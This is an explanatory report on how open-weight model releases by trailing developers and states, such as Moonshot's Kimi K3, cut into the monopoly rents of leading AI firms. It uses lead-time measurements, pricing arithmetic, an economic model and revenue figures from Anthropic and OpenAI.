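# Open release of AI models by lagging firms and states to deny leaders monopoly profits

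## Open weights, frontier leads and the profits at stake

An AI developer that trails its rivals can publish its model for anyone to download and run. If the model is nearly as good as the ones the leading companies sell, it limits what those companies can charge. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI prompted a public argument about this on 16 July 2026, when it announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several rankings, and promised to release it for download on 27 July. The Decoder reported that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, replied that such models are "inherently decelerationist" because they slow further investment in AI. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, agreed with Ball about the direction of the effect but doubted its size, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic would still be among the most valuable companies in the world with thinner margins.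 *Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball, objected that he was applying economic intuitions to a field that has historically behaved unlike ordinary markets, and *Moonshot's Red Queen* called the fear that K3 would displace the leading models unfounded.

### Weights, hosts and two kinds of cost

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can predict text and then generate it, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for others to download. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded a Chinese company's model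 from a file-sharing site for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any requests to the company.

Open weights alone do not make a model open source, because the standard definition of open source also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. The difference hardly matters for prices, since a customer needs only the weights to run a model.

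Customers also need hardware, and few have enough to run a model of K3's size. Hosts run published models on their own machines and sell access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text by which the industry measures use), twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Hosts also help a lagging developer that is short of hardware. Moonshot had to stop taking new K3 subscriptions within three days of the launch, and other companies' machines could serve the customers it turned away.

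The cost of training a model is the same however many customers it has, while the cost of serving it, meaning the computing needed to answer requests, grows with sales. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a provider that spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, and so spends $50 million to earn $100 million, whatever it spent on research. Publishing a model's weights removes the training cost for everyone except the developer who paid it, but doesn't change the serving cost, so a "free" model still costs money to use.

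### The rent on a lead

Suppose a leader launches a model that nobody else can match. It charges $10 per million tokens, spends $4 per million on serving them (counting an ordinary return on the machines) and sells 100 trillion tokens a month. Its margin over serving cost then comes to $600 million a month. If six months pass before an open model of equal ability appears, the leader collects $3.6 billion that it could not have earned under competition, because hosts of an equal model would have bid the price down towards $4. This is its monopoly rent:

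rent = (price − serving cost) × tokens sold per month × months of lead

The leader's rent is the product of its margin, volume and lead time, so halving any one of them halves the rent. An open model that cuts each of the three by a fifth leaves the leader about $1.8 billion, roughly half of what it would otherwise have had.

The same money has to cover the cost of training. If the model cost $3 billion to train, a six-month lead leaves $600 million, a five-month lead leaves nothing and a four-month lead leaves a loss of $600 million. Some economists would use "rent" only for what remains after training costs. The wider sense, which includes the money that covers training, fits this subject better because hosts didn't pay for the training and can set prices that don't recover its cost.

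The example simplifies real markets by assuming that the price falls to serving cost on the day the matching model arrives, that no customer stays with the leader out of habit, and that the leader has nothing newer to sell.

### How far open models trail

Each month of lead is worth $600 million in the example, so a seven-month lead is worth $3 billion more than a two-month lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement, dated 3 December 2026. It takes the scores of major open models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was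 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The 93 days overstate the lead time because they include the 29 that had passed since Moonshot published the weights. The distance was 64 days on 4 November, when hosts could first offer the model, and that is the better estimate of how long Fable 5.1's level of ability went without an open match. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, so competition from Moonshot itself may have begun somewhat sooner. Raschka's dates also imply that the previous Anthropic model, Fable 5, kept its lead on this index for at most 148 days.

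The estimated lag depends heavily on the index used, as Kimi K3 shows. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind when its weights were released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) puts it between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on another Artificial Analysis ranking, the Intelligence Index, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Part of the spread arises because Raschka counts from the release of the weights and the other analysis counts from the announcement. Most of it comes from how the indexes score models. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and to short programming problems, both strengths of K3. The ECI estimates how difficult each test is and how sharply it separates models of similar ability, then finds the single score that best predicts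 all of a model's results. Poor results on hard mathematics, where K3 still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model, lowered its ECI score. That score was preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the ECI, has published an average for 2026 and a separate figure for cybersecurity, and its *Open-weight models* adds one for spatial reasoning. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can finish. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a range from the UK government's AI security institute. CAISI ran nine tests on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another Chinese open model.

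| What the tests cover | Date | Distance behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (ECI), average since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | about 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cybersecurity (ECI version) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
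| Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |

Public tests may make open models look stronger than they are. On a well-known public set of programming problems, CAISI scored Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a CAISI test that involves rewriting a working program in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. Tuning models to familiar tests would produce this wider gap, but so would a public test that has become too easy to tell strong models apart. These scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

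The leaders' income depends on their lead in the work that customers pay for. Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open models struggled even on the kind of well-defined tasks that the best closed models did well. Mozilla, however, finds that either kind of model is adequate for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. A leader's lead time therefore varies by task. It may already be zero for routine work but longer than any of the general indexes suggest for the hardest work.

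Cloutier and colleagues find that the lead of closed models has shrunk across three eras of language models (early scaling, reasoning and agentic). With each new era, open models took half as long to match the era's first closed model. This finding rests on only two halvings, and the team chose its tests partly by taste. Raschka's dates show a less regular pattern: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and K3 was 95. But the two methods measure different things, because Raschka compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score, not with the first closed model of an era.

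Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can help lagging developers catch up faster. Selling access to a model exposes its outputs to rivals, so a leader that profits from its model can also shorten its own lead. Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. Interconnects judged that it contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, whereas *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* credits it with at least some of the Chinese laboratories' progress. American developers use the method too. The US laboratory Thinking Machines used outputs from an earlier Kimi model in making its own model, Inkling, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

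All these figures measure past leads, but a leader deciding whether to pay for a training run needs to know how long its next lead will last. The next lead can be longer than the current gap if the leader has just made a large jump. In July 2026 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected that Chinese models would need roughly 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, even though K3 was only about five months behind on the same index. The figures also leave out models the leaders have built but not released. An unreleased model can speed up its owner's research but earns nothing from customers, so a leader can be further ahead in ability than in sales.

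### What it would mean to deter a leader

"Deterring" a leader could mean getting it to spend less on research and the computing used for it. It could also mean getting it to release models more slowly or take more care before each release, such as by testing longer for dangerous abilities or holding a model back.

Research spending and the pace of release can move separately and even in opposite directions. A company with thinner margins might cut its research budget and still release sooner, hoping to sell each model for a while before an open one catches up. Another might keep spending its investors' money but spend less time on safety tests. Ball's claim is about investment. *Moonshot's Red Queen* predicts a larger effect on safety, because laboratories will have to decide how to act if they expect a new capability to be public two months later.

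Longer testing before release can shorten a leader's lead. In the earlier example, a leader that tests for an extra month gives up $600 million if the matching open model will arrive on a fixed date regardless. If the laggard depends on distilling the launched model, the match arrives later too, and the delay costs the leader much less. How much pressure an open competitor puts on a leader to shorten testing therefore depends on how the competitor catches up.

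Leaders also slow down for reasons unrelated to open models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have been holding back their strongest systems in mid-2026 because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. A leader's late release after a strong open model appears is therefore weak evidence that the open model deterred it. Stronger evidence would compare the leader's behavior with what it would have done without the open release, to establish whether the release took away enough monopoly profit to change the leader's research spending, release dates or precautions, and in which direction.

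An open release has the same effect on prices whatever the laggard intended. "Rent denial" refers only to cases in which a developer or a state publishes a model in order to reduce a rival's rent. According to Interconnects, which accepts that open models cut the leaders' margins, Chinese laboratories first published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback. Even Ball, who fears the economic effect, does not describe it as a plan. The Decoder reports that he attributes 75% of the Chinese government's tolerance of such releases to strategic blindness, and most of the rest to a shortage of computing power that American export controls helped to cause.

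## How a free model pushes down a leader's prices

In practice, the leader's price falls in several steps after an equal open model appears, and it can stall at any of them. The earlier example assumed an immediate fall to serving cost. First, several hosts have to offer the open model. Customers can switch hosts without changing models, so each host has a reason to undercut the others while the price is above its serving cost. Buyers then compare the leader's price with the hosts' prices, and the leader has to offer enough extra quality to justify the difference.

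Companies quickly begin hosting open models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. The number of companies serving models there grew from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by December. Fourteen open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. Hosts of open models changed their prices far more often than sellers of closed models. They also charged about 90% less per token for models with the same benchmark score.

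### The ceiling on the leader's price

A buyer who can choose freely between the two models will pay the leader no more than this:

highest price for the leader's model = hosts' price for the free model + value of the leader's extra quality

All three amounts are per task. If a task either succeeds or fails, the extra quality is worth the difference in success rates times the cost of a failure.

Tests that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran in July give realistic prices for free models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost an average of $0.04 per task and Kimi K3 cost $0.94. The success rates and failure costs below are invented.

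Sorting customer emails is an easy task. Suppose a free model costs 4 cents per email to run and sorts 98% of emails correctly, the leader's model sorts 99% correctly, and each mistake costs $1 of staff time. The leader's extra accuracy saves an average of one cent per email, so the leader can charge at most 5 cents per email.

Finding a fault in a large program is much harder. Suppose a free model costs $0.94 per task and succeeds 70% of the time, the leader's model succeeds 80% of the time, and each failure costs $30 of an engineer's time. The leader's higher success rate is now worth $3 per task, so the most it can charge is $3.94. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $2.75 per task on the same Artificial Analysis tests, which would be well below that ceiling.

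If hosts halve the price of the free models, the ceiling on email sorting drops by 40%, to 3 cents, but the ceiling on fault-finding drops by only 12%, to $3.47. If a new open model instead halves the gap in success rates, the ceiling on fault-finding drops to $2.44, so the leader can no longer charge $2.75. A leader that sells mainly difficult work is therefore threatened more by a laggard's next model than by a price war among hosts.

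Buyers on OpenRouter divide in roughly this way. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the best available, while weaker models dominated translation and role-play. A leader can respond by selling several models at different prices. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to The Decoder, they cost $1.04, $0.55 and $0.21 per task. The cheaper versions let OpenAI compete for easy work without lowering Sol's price.

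A free model pushes down a leader's prices only if it is the buyer's best alternative. OpenAI's Sol nearly matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on combined benchmarks at about a third of the cost, so OpenAI may have limited Anthropic's prices more than any open model did.

### What hosts pay and what they charge

Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, on the day K3's weights were released, that they are a 1.56-terabyte download. Serving the model still costs money, and *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as shifting that cost from the developer to its users.

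SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts the hardware cost of serving K3 at $0.08 to $0.30 per million tokens, depending on the chip and how fast each user receives an answer. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens, and $0.30 per million cached input tokens, which the host has already processed and stored. A typical mix of the three averages $2.31 per million tokens.

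Those figures overstate the hosts' margin. SemiAnalysis measured the cost on recorded coding sessions, in which most tokens are cached and therefore sell for $0.30. It also assumed that the host is a large cloud company that owns its chips. A host that rents chips, or leaves some idle, has higher costs.

Even so, competition between hosts has hardly lowered K3's price. *Kimi K3* (2026), a comparison published by the host DeepInfra, lists eight companies besides Moonshot that were serving the model in November. Seven charged the same price as Moonshot, and DeepInfra charged 5% less. The hosts differed much more in speed, with Nebius producing 228 tokens a second and Moonshot 47. Doubleword, another host, charges half price to customers who can wait overnight, so the standard price is probably well above the cost of serving the model.

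Part of the explanation may be that a host gains little by undercutting other hosts. Demirer and colleagues used daily price changes to estimate how customers respond when one host of a model becomes cheaper than another. A 10% price cut raised the host's sales by only slightly more than 10%, which leaves its revenue about the same and its costs higher. This is a short-run estimate, and more customers may switch if a price difference lasts.

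The license can also keep prices up. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue. Almost every cloud host exceeds that threshold, according to the blog Interconnected. If the agreement includes a fee per token, the fee becomes part of the host's serving cost, and competition can't push the price below it.

### Thompson's three suppliers

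A leader can make money even at a fully competitive price if its serving cost is low enough. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, makes this argument using an example of three suppliers of an identical product. Each can produce ten units, and buyers want 25 units at a price of $20.

| Supplier | Cost per unit | Units sold at $20 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 10 | $100 |
| B | $15 | 10 | $50 |
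| C | $20 | 5 | $0 |

A and B can produce only 20 units between them, so the price has to be high enough to keep C in the market. C earns nothing towards its research or its debts and eventually goes bankrupt. The price then rises until someone replaces C.

Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are in A's position. They serve very many customers, their models need fewer tokens to reach an answer, and they have months to make each model cheaper to run before a rival matches it. He doubts that Chinese models cost less to serve. In his view, they look cheap because the leaders are short of computing power and charge far more than they could if supply met demand.

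The argument depends on the free model being expensive to serve. Suppose a fourth supplier can produce any quantity at $12 a unit. The price would fall to $12, B and C would sell nothing, and A's profit would drop from $100 to $20. Anyone with the hardware can measure what K3 costs to serve, but outsiders can't do the same for Sol, so Thompson's ranking of the suppliers remains a judgment.

Open weights also weaken the last step of his example, in which prices recover because C goes bankrupt. A host can stay in business at prices that would bankrupt a developer, and if it fails anyway, another company can download the same weights and take its place.

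### Price per token and price per task

K3's list prices are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with the $5 and $30 that OpenAI charged for Sol at its launch in the same month. The difference in cost per task is smaller, because customers pay for all the tokens a model uses and K3 uses more of them. K3 would cost as much as Sol if it used 67% more tokens on a task that was all input (5 ÷ 3), or twice as many on a task that was all output (30 ÷ 15). Most tasks fall between the two. With 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, Sol costs $1.10 and K3 costs $0.60, so K3's price advantage disappears if it needs 83% more of both.

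In July, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of only 10%. The number of tokens Sol used would have cost between $0.52 and $0.62 at K3's prices, which implies that K3 used roughly 50% to 80% more tokens.

By September OpenAI had lowered Sol's list price to $4 and $20, so K3 could use only a third more tokens than Sol before losing its cost advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the two on a newer set of tests at several effort settings, which control how long each model reasons.

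| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 44 | $1.18 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 44 | $2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 34 | $0.26 |
| Kimi K3, low | 30 | $1.15 |

At an equal score of 44, Sol, the closed model, was 41% cheaper than K3. Sol would have cost at most $1.77 at its launch prices, so it would have been cheaper even without its price cut. On these tests, K3 was therefore too expensive to effectively cap Sol's price.

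Long tasks can make the difference even larger. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports on office assignments that require spreadsheets and presentations. K3 outperformed every model except Fable 5, but it averaged 83 steps per assignment, compared with 50 for Sol. Each assignment cost $10.57 with K3, more than with Claude Opus 4.8, even though Opus has higher list prices.

The 90% discount that Demirer and colleagues found is per token, so buyers may save less than that on a finished task. Some open models are still cheap by either measure. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task in the July tests, a third of what K3 cost, and scored 51 to K3's 57. For work that a model like GLM-5.2 can do well enough, it puts more pressure on the leaders' prices than K3 does.

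### When buyers can't or won't switch

When computing power is short, hosts of a free model don't have the chips to take on many of the leader's customers, however good the model is, so the leader can keep charging a high price. Thompson calls this high price a "price umbrella" because it also shelters weaker suppliers. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices once they have enough capacity, and to make up the difference by selling more. A free model published during a shortage may therefore affect prices only after the shortage ends.

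Switching also costs money, because a company has to test the new model, rewrite its instructions and check that its software still works. These costs raise the maximum price the leader can charge existing customers. If switching would cost $20,000 and a company runs 100,000 tasks a year, the leader can charge it up to 20 cents more per task in the first year. For a company that runs ten million tasks a year, the same $20,000 is only a fifth of a cent per task, so the heaviest users have the strongest reason to switch.

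In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that many buyers on OpenRouter stayed with a closed model even when an open one was cheaper and did better on benchmarks. They could not tell how much of this was due to switching costs and how much to brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models or a lack of information. Nagle told MIT Sloan that some companies have valid reasons to stay, including the cost of switching, while others act on misconceptions. How long a leader's prices hold depends partly on the reason buyers stay, because misconceptions can disappear faster than the cost of rebuilding software.

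Many customers never compare models, because they buy a product built around one. Thompson observes that people tend to keep whichever programming tool they start with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. A cheaper model doesn't help these customers unless it comes with a tool they like as much.

A leader also collects data on how customers use its model, and Thompson expects that data to improve the next version. A large customer base can therefore help the leader rebuild its quality advantage each time a laggard catches up. The leader also has a reason to charge less than the ceiling allows, because it loses future data from every customer who moves to an open model.

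### How an incumbent prepares for a rival

The formula treats the leader's model as fixed, but a leader that expects competition can change its price and how open its model is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes that choice over two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer is the only supplier to a company that builds an application on its model. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at a low fee.

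The incumbent begins by choosing a high or a low fee and a level of openness, which can range from good documentation to downloadable weights. Greater openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer invests more in its application and uses the model more. That use teaches the customer things that help only with the incumbent's model. But the information the incumbent publishes also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. In the second period the incumbent has to match the rival's low fee, and it keeps the customer only if

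strength of learning × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The left side measures what the customer would lose by leaving, and the right side how much the incumbent's own disclosures help the rival.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong learning is. When learning is weak, keeping the customer would require so much secrecy that the incumbent does better to charge the high fee, open its model fully and let the customer go. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest. When learning is stronger, the incumbent switches to Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness so that the customer stays. When learning is stronger still, it chooses Dominate and charges the low fee from the start, which encourages so much use that it can be fairly open and still keep the customer.

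The table shows one case for each strategy, using values from the paper's illustrations: a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. The last column shows what the incumbent would earn if no rival ever entered the market. It would then charge the high fee and open its model fully in both periods.

| Strength of learning | Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Total fee income | Income without a rival |
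|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 20.5 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | 21.7 |

The rival reduces the incumbent's income by between 57% and 61% in these cases, even where the rival never wins the customer. Under Dominate, the price falls before the rival's model exists, so a study that measured only price cuts after an open release would miss part of the effect. The effect on the incumbent's openness is less predictable. The prospect of a rival leaves openness unchanged in the first case, cuts it by more than three-quarters in the second and reduces it only slightly in the third.

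These percentages depend on the chosen values and on strong assumptions that the two models are equally capable, neither developer spends anything on research, and the rival's fee is fixed. The leader therefore has no quality advantage to raise its price ceiling, and only the customer's experience with its model protects it. A leader with a better model could keep the customer at a higher fee. Xu and colleagues also find that the incumbent has more difficulty keeping customers who can apply part of their experience to the rival's model.

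## How much revenue and margin the leaders have lost

An open model can cut a leader's profit even while the leader's revenue grows. In the earlier example, a leader charges $10 per million tokens, spends $4 on serving them and sells 100 trillion tokens a month. If competition forces it to halve its price and it then sells three times as many tokens, its monthly revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but its margin over serving cost falls from $600 million to $300 million. Estimating the lost profit therefore requires sales volume and serving cost as well as price.

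Estimates of the damage therefore have to combine list prices, shares of tokens and spending, and the leaders' revenue and margins. Competition between closed developers, which was fierce in the second half of 2026, also affects all of these.

### List prices and the prices customers pay

List prices are the easiest indicator to follow because developers publish them. By the end of August, OpenAI had announced price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for Terra, the two cheaper versions of its model, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). Anthropic had dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5. By September, OpenAI had cut Sol's price by 20% for input tokens and a third for output tokens.

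| Model | Cut in list price | Sales needed to keep revenue level | Cost per task in July | Cost per task after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 80% | 5 times as many tokens | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| Terra | 20% | 1.25 times | $0.55 | $0.44 |
| Sol | 20% to 33% | 1.25 to 1.5 times | $1.04 | $0.69 to $0.83 |

The July costs come from the Artificial Analysis tests. The last column assumes that those tests used the old prices and that each model still uses the same number of tokens per task. If so, the price cut brought Luna's cost down to $0.04, the same as DeepSeek's V4 Pro in those tests. A free model should have this effect on easy work, where a closed model's extra quality is worth little.

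Sol fits the explanation less well. Its output price fell further than Terra's, although Sol does harder work, for which open models are weaker substitutes. *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-6 models in September, so OpenAI may have been discounting an older model. Developers also cut prices when their models become cheaper to serve, and a list price isn't enough to tell which of these reasons applied.

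List prices also don't show planned increases that were cancelled. Anthropic gave up revenue it had planned on when it left Sonnet 5 at $10 per million output tokens, but its list price didn't change. Liu compares that price with the $4.40 that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, charges for GLM-5.2, and treats Chinese competition as the reason American companies are charging less. The timing and the price difference are consistent with that explanation, but they don't rule out pressure from OpenAI.

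Many customers don't pay the list price. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and most buyers can choose among several models. According to 陈, the average price businesses pay fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. This average is closer than list prices to what developers earn per token, but it can fall even when no developer changes its prices. A company that moves its email sorting from an expensive model to a cheap one lowers the average, whether the cheap model is open or closed.

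陈 names OpenAI as the first threat to Anthropic's prices and Chinese open models as the second. OpenAI launched GPT-6 at half its previous price, and Anthropic then priced Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than the model it replaced.

### Shares of tokens and spending

On OpenRouter, models' share of tokens, or how much of the work they do, differs widely from their share of spending, or how much of the money they bring in. Liu reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in the month to August were Chinese, but Chinese models led spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. These counts are by country, and some open models are American, so they only roughly show the position of open models.

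Price accounts for much of the difference. In the summer of 2025, open models on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens and closed models cost $1.86, so an open model had to process about eight tokens to bring in as much revenue as a closed model did from one. Token shares also overstate the leaders' losses, because some customers would not have bought those tokens at the leaders' prices.

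Spending shares can also understate the leaders' losses. If every seller halves its prices and sells the same number of tokens, all the shares stay the same while total revenue halves. A leader that cuts its price to keep a customer also keeps its share. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open models can set the price without winning market share.

The leaders also take spending from each other. 陈 reports that developers on OpenRouter spent more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's for 133 weeks in a row. OpenAI moved ahead in the week of 7 to 13 September 2026, after launching GPT-6. Anthropic's share of spending would have fallen that week even if nobody had switched to an open model.

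OpenRouter also covers very little of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled between 0.3% and about 1% of language model use through APIs in 2025. It attracts developers who like to compare models, and it makes switching easy. Companies with strict security requirements often buy directly from the company that makes the model instead. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions don't pass through OpenRouter, and neither does work that customers do with open models on their own machines. Liu describes Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs GLM-5.2 on a local server for some of the tasks he used to give Claude Code. Anthropic loses the revenue from those tasks, but the tokens don't appear in any marketplace's data.

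Ramp's data on spending by US businesses over the same months show Anthropic still ahead of OpenAI after it lost its lead on OpenRouter. 陈 cites Ramp's finding that 43.8% of the businesses it tracks pay Anthropic and 39.8% pay OpenAI. Large companies switch slowly, partly because they have to repeat their security reviews. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) also expects slow switching to protect the company. It judges that open models from Meta and DeepSeek narrow the gap on benchmarks but don't replace Claude Code's links to a customer's other systems.

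However, revenue can fall sharply while the number of paying customers stays the same. Ramp also found that the top 1% of customers account for about 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so this could happen if a few of them moved most of their work to an open model. These customers also have the strongest reason to switch because they are the heaviest users.

### The sales that open models have not won

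Nagle and Yue tried to measure how much more business open models would win if buyers cared only about price and benchmark scores. They collected daily usage and price figures from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and matched the models with their scores on four well-known benchmarks. To estimate revenue, they multiplied each model's tokens by the lowest price any host offered.

Open models processed 21% of the tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, earned $76,000. The difference in quality was much smaller. Weighted by use, open models scored 90% as high as closed ones on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

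In Nagle and Yue's regression, open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same prices and benchmark scores. The range reflects different choices of benchmarks and controls, and the result was not statistically significant in every version. In one of their examples, Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on the science questions and by 52% to 46% on a programming benchmark. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users.

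To put a value on such cases, they ran a simulation covering 14 weeks from June to August. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's use to it. Total spending fell by a median of 71%, with a range of 57% to 80% depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among several suitable open models.

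Nagle and Yue then applied that median to the whole market. They estimated the market at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extending a first-half estimate that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures had based on a survey of companies' spending. This gives a saving of $24.8 billion. Other estimates of the market's size and the rate of saving give figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The $24.8 billion is revenue that closed developers kept, so it indicates how much they could still lose, but it is probably too high. Eastwood notes in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. The simulation also compares prices per token, although an open model may need more tokens to finish the same task. Closed developers would presumably cut their prices before letting so many customers leave. Part of the saving doesn't require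 open models, because some customers could switch to a cheaper closed model, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service built for trying different models, so customers elsewhere may be even less willing to switch. Nagle and Yue therefore think their data understate how much buyers underuse open models, given the models' price and quality.

### Anthropic's accounts

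A company's accounts cover all its sales, including subscriptions and direct contracts. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. A week later it filed an amended version with third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describe the amended filing. Sacra, a research company, compares Anthropic's revenue with its spending on computing and infrastructure.

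| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Revenue was twelve times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Some of those customers may have left, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a general move to open models.

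Anthropic attributes its worse margins mainly to the cost of computing. It spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. The quarter's expenses also included $2 billion of accounting charges for a program that matches employees' donations. The adjusted margin excludes those charges and share-based pay. The company returned to a loss after the second quarter, its only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

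None of these figures is a gross margin, which would subtract only the cost of serving customers from revenue. Sacra notes that Anthropic's computing spending covers more than serving customers. A leader that rents extra machines for research will therefore have a lower adjusted margin, even if it earns just as much on each token it sells. To measure monopoly rent, outsiders would need the gross margin for each model, preferably with separate figures for easy and difficult work.

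Anthropic's prospectus mentions open competition, at least indirectly. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarizes its warnings about China, including one about rivals who copy Anthropic's models by distillation. Anthropic says this could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch their own at lower cost. The warning covers any company that distills, whether or not it publishes the weights. It describes a risk, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic has already lost sales this way.

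### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI does not publish full accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. This was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Annualized revenue projects a year's sales from a short period, sometimes a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure.

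The report blames the shortfall partly on GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. One of them recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for programming. Forlini also mentions Google's new Neon model, which has been gaining users on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's strength among business customers. The only open model Forlini mentions is Ergo, which Amazon launched in December, too late to have affected the November figure.

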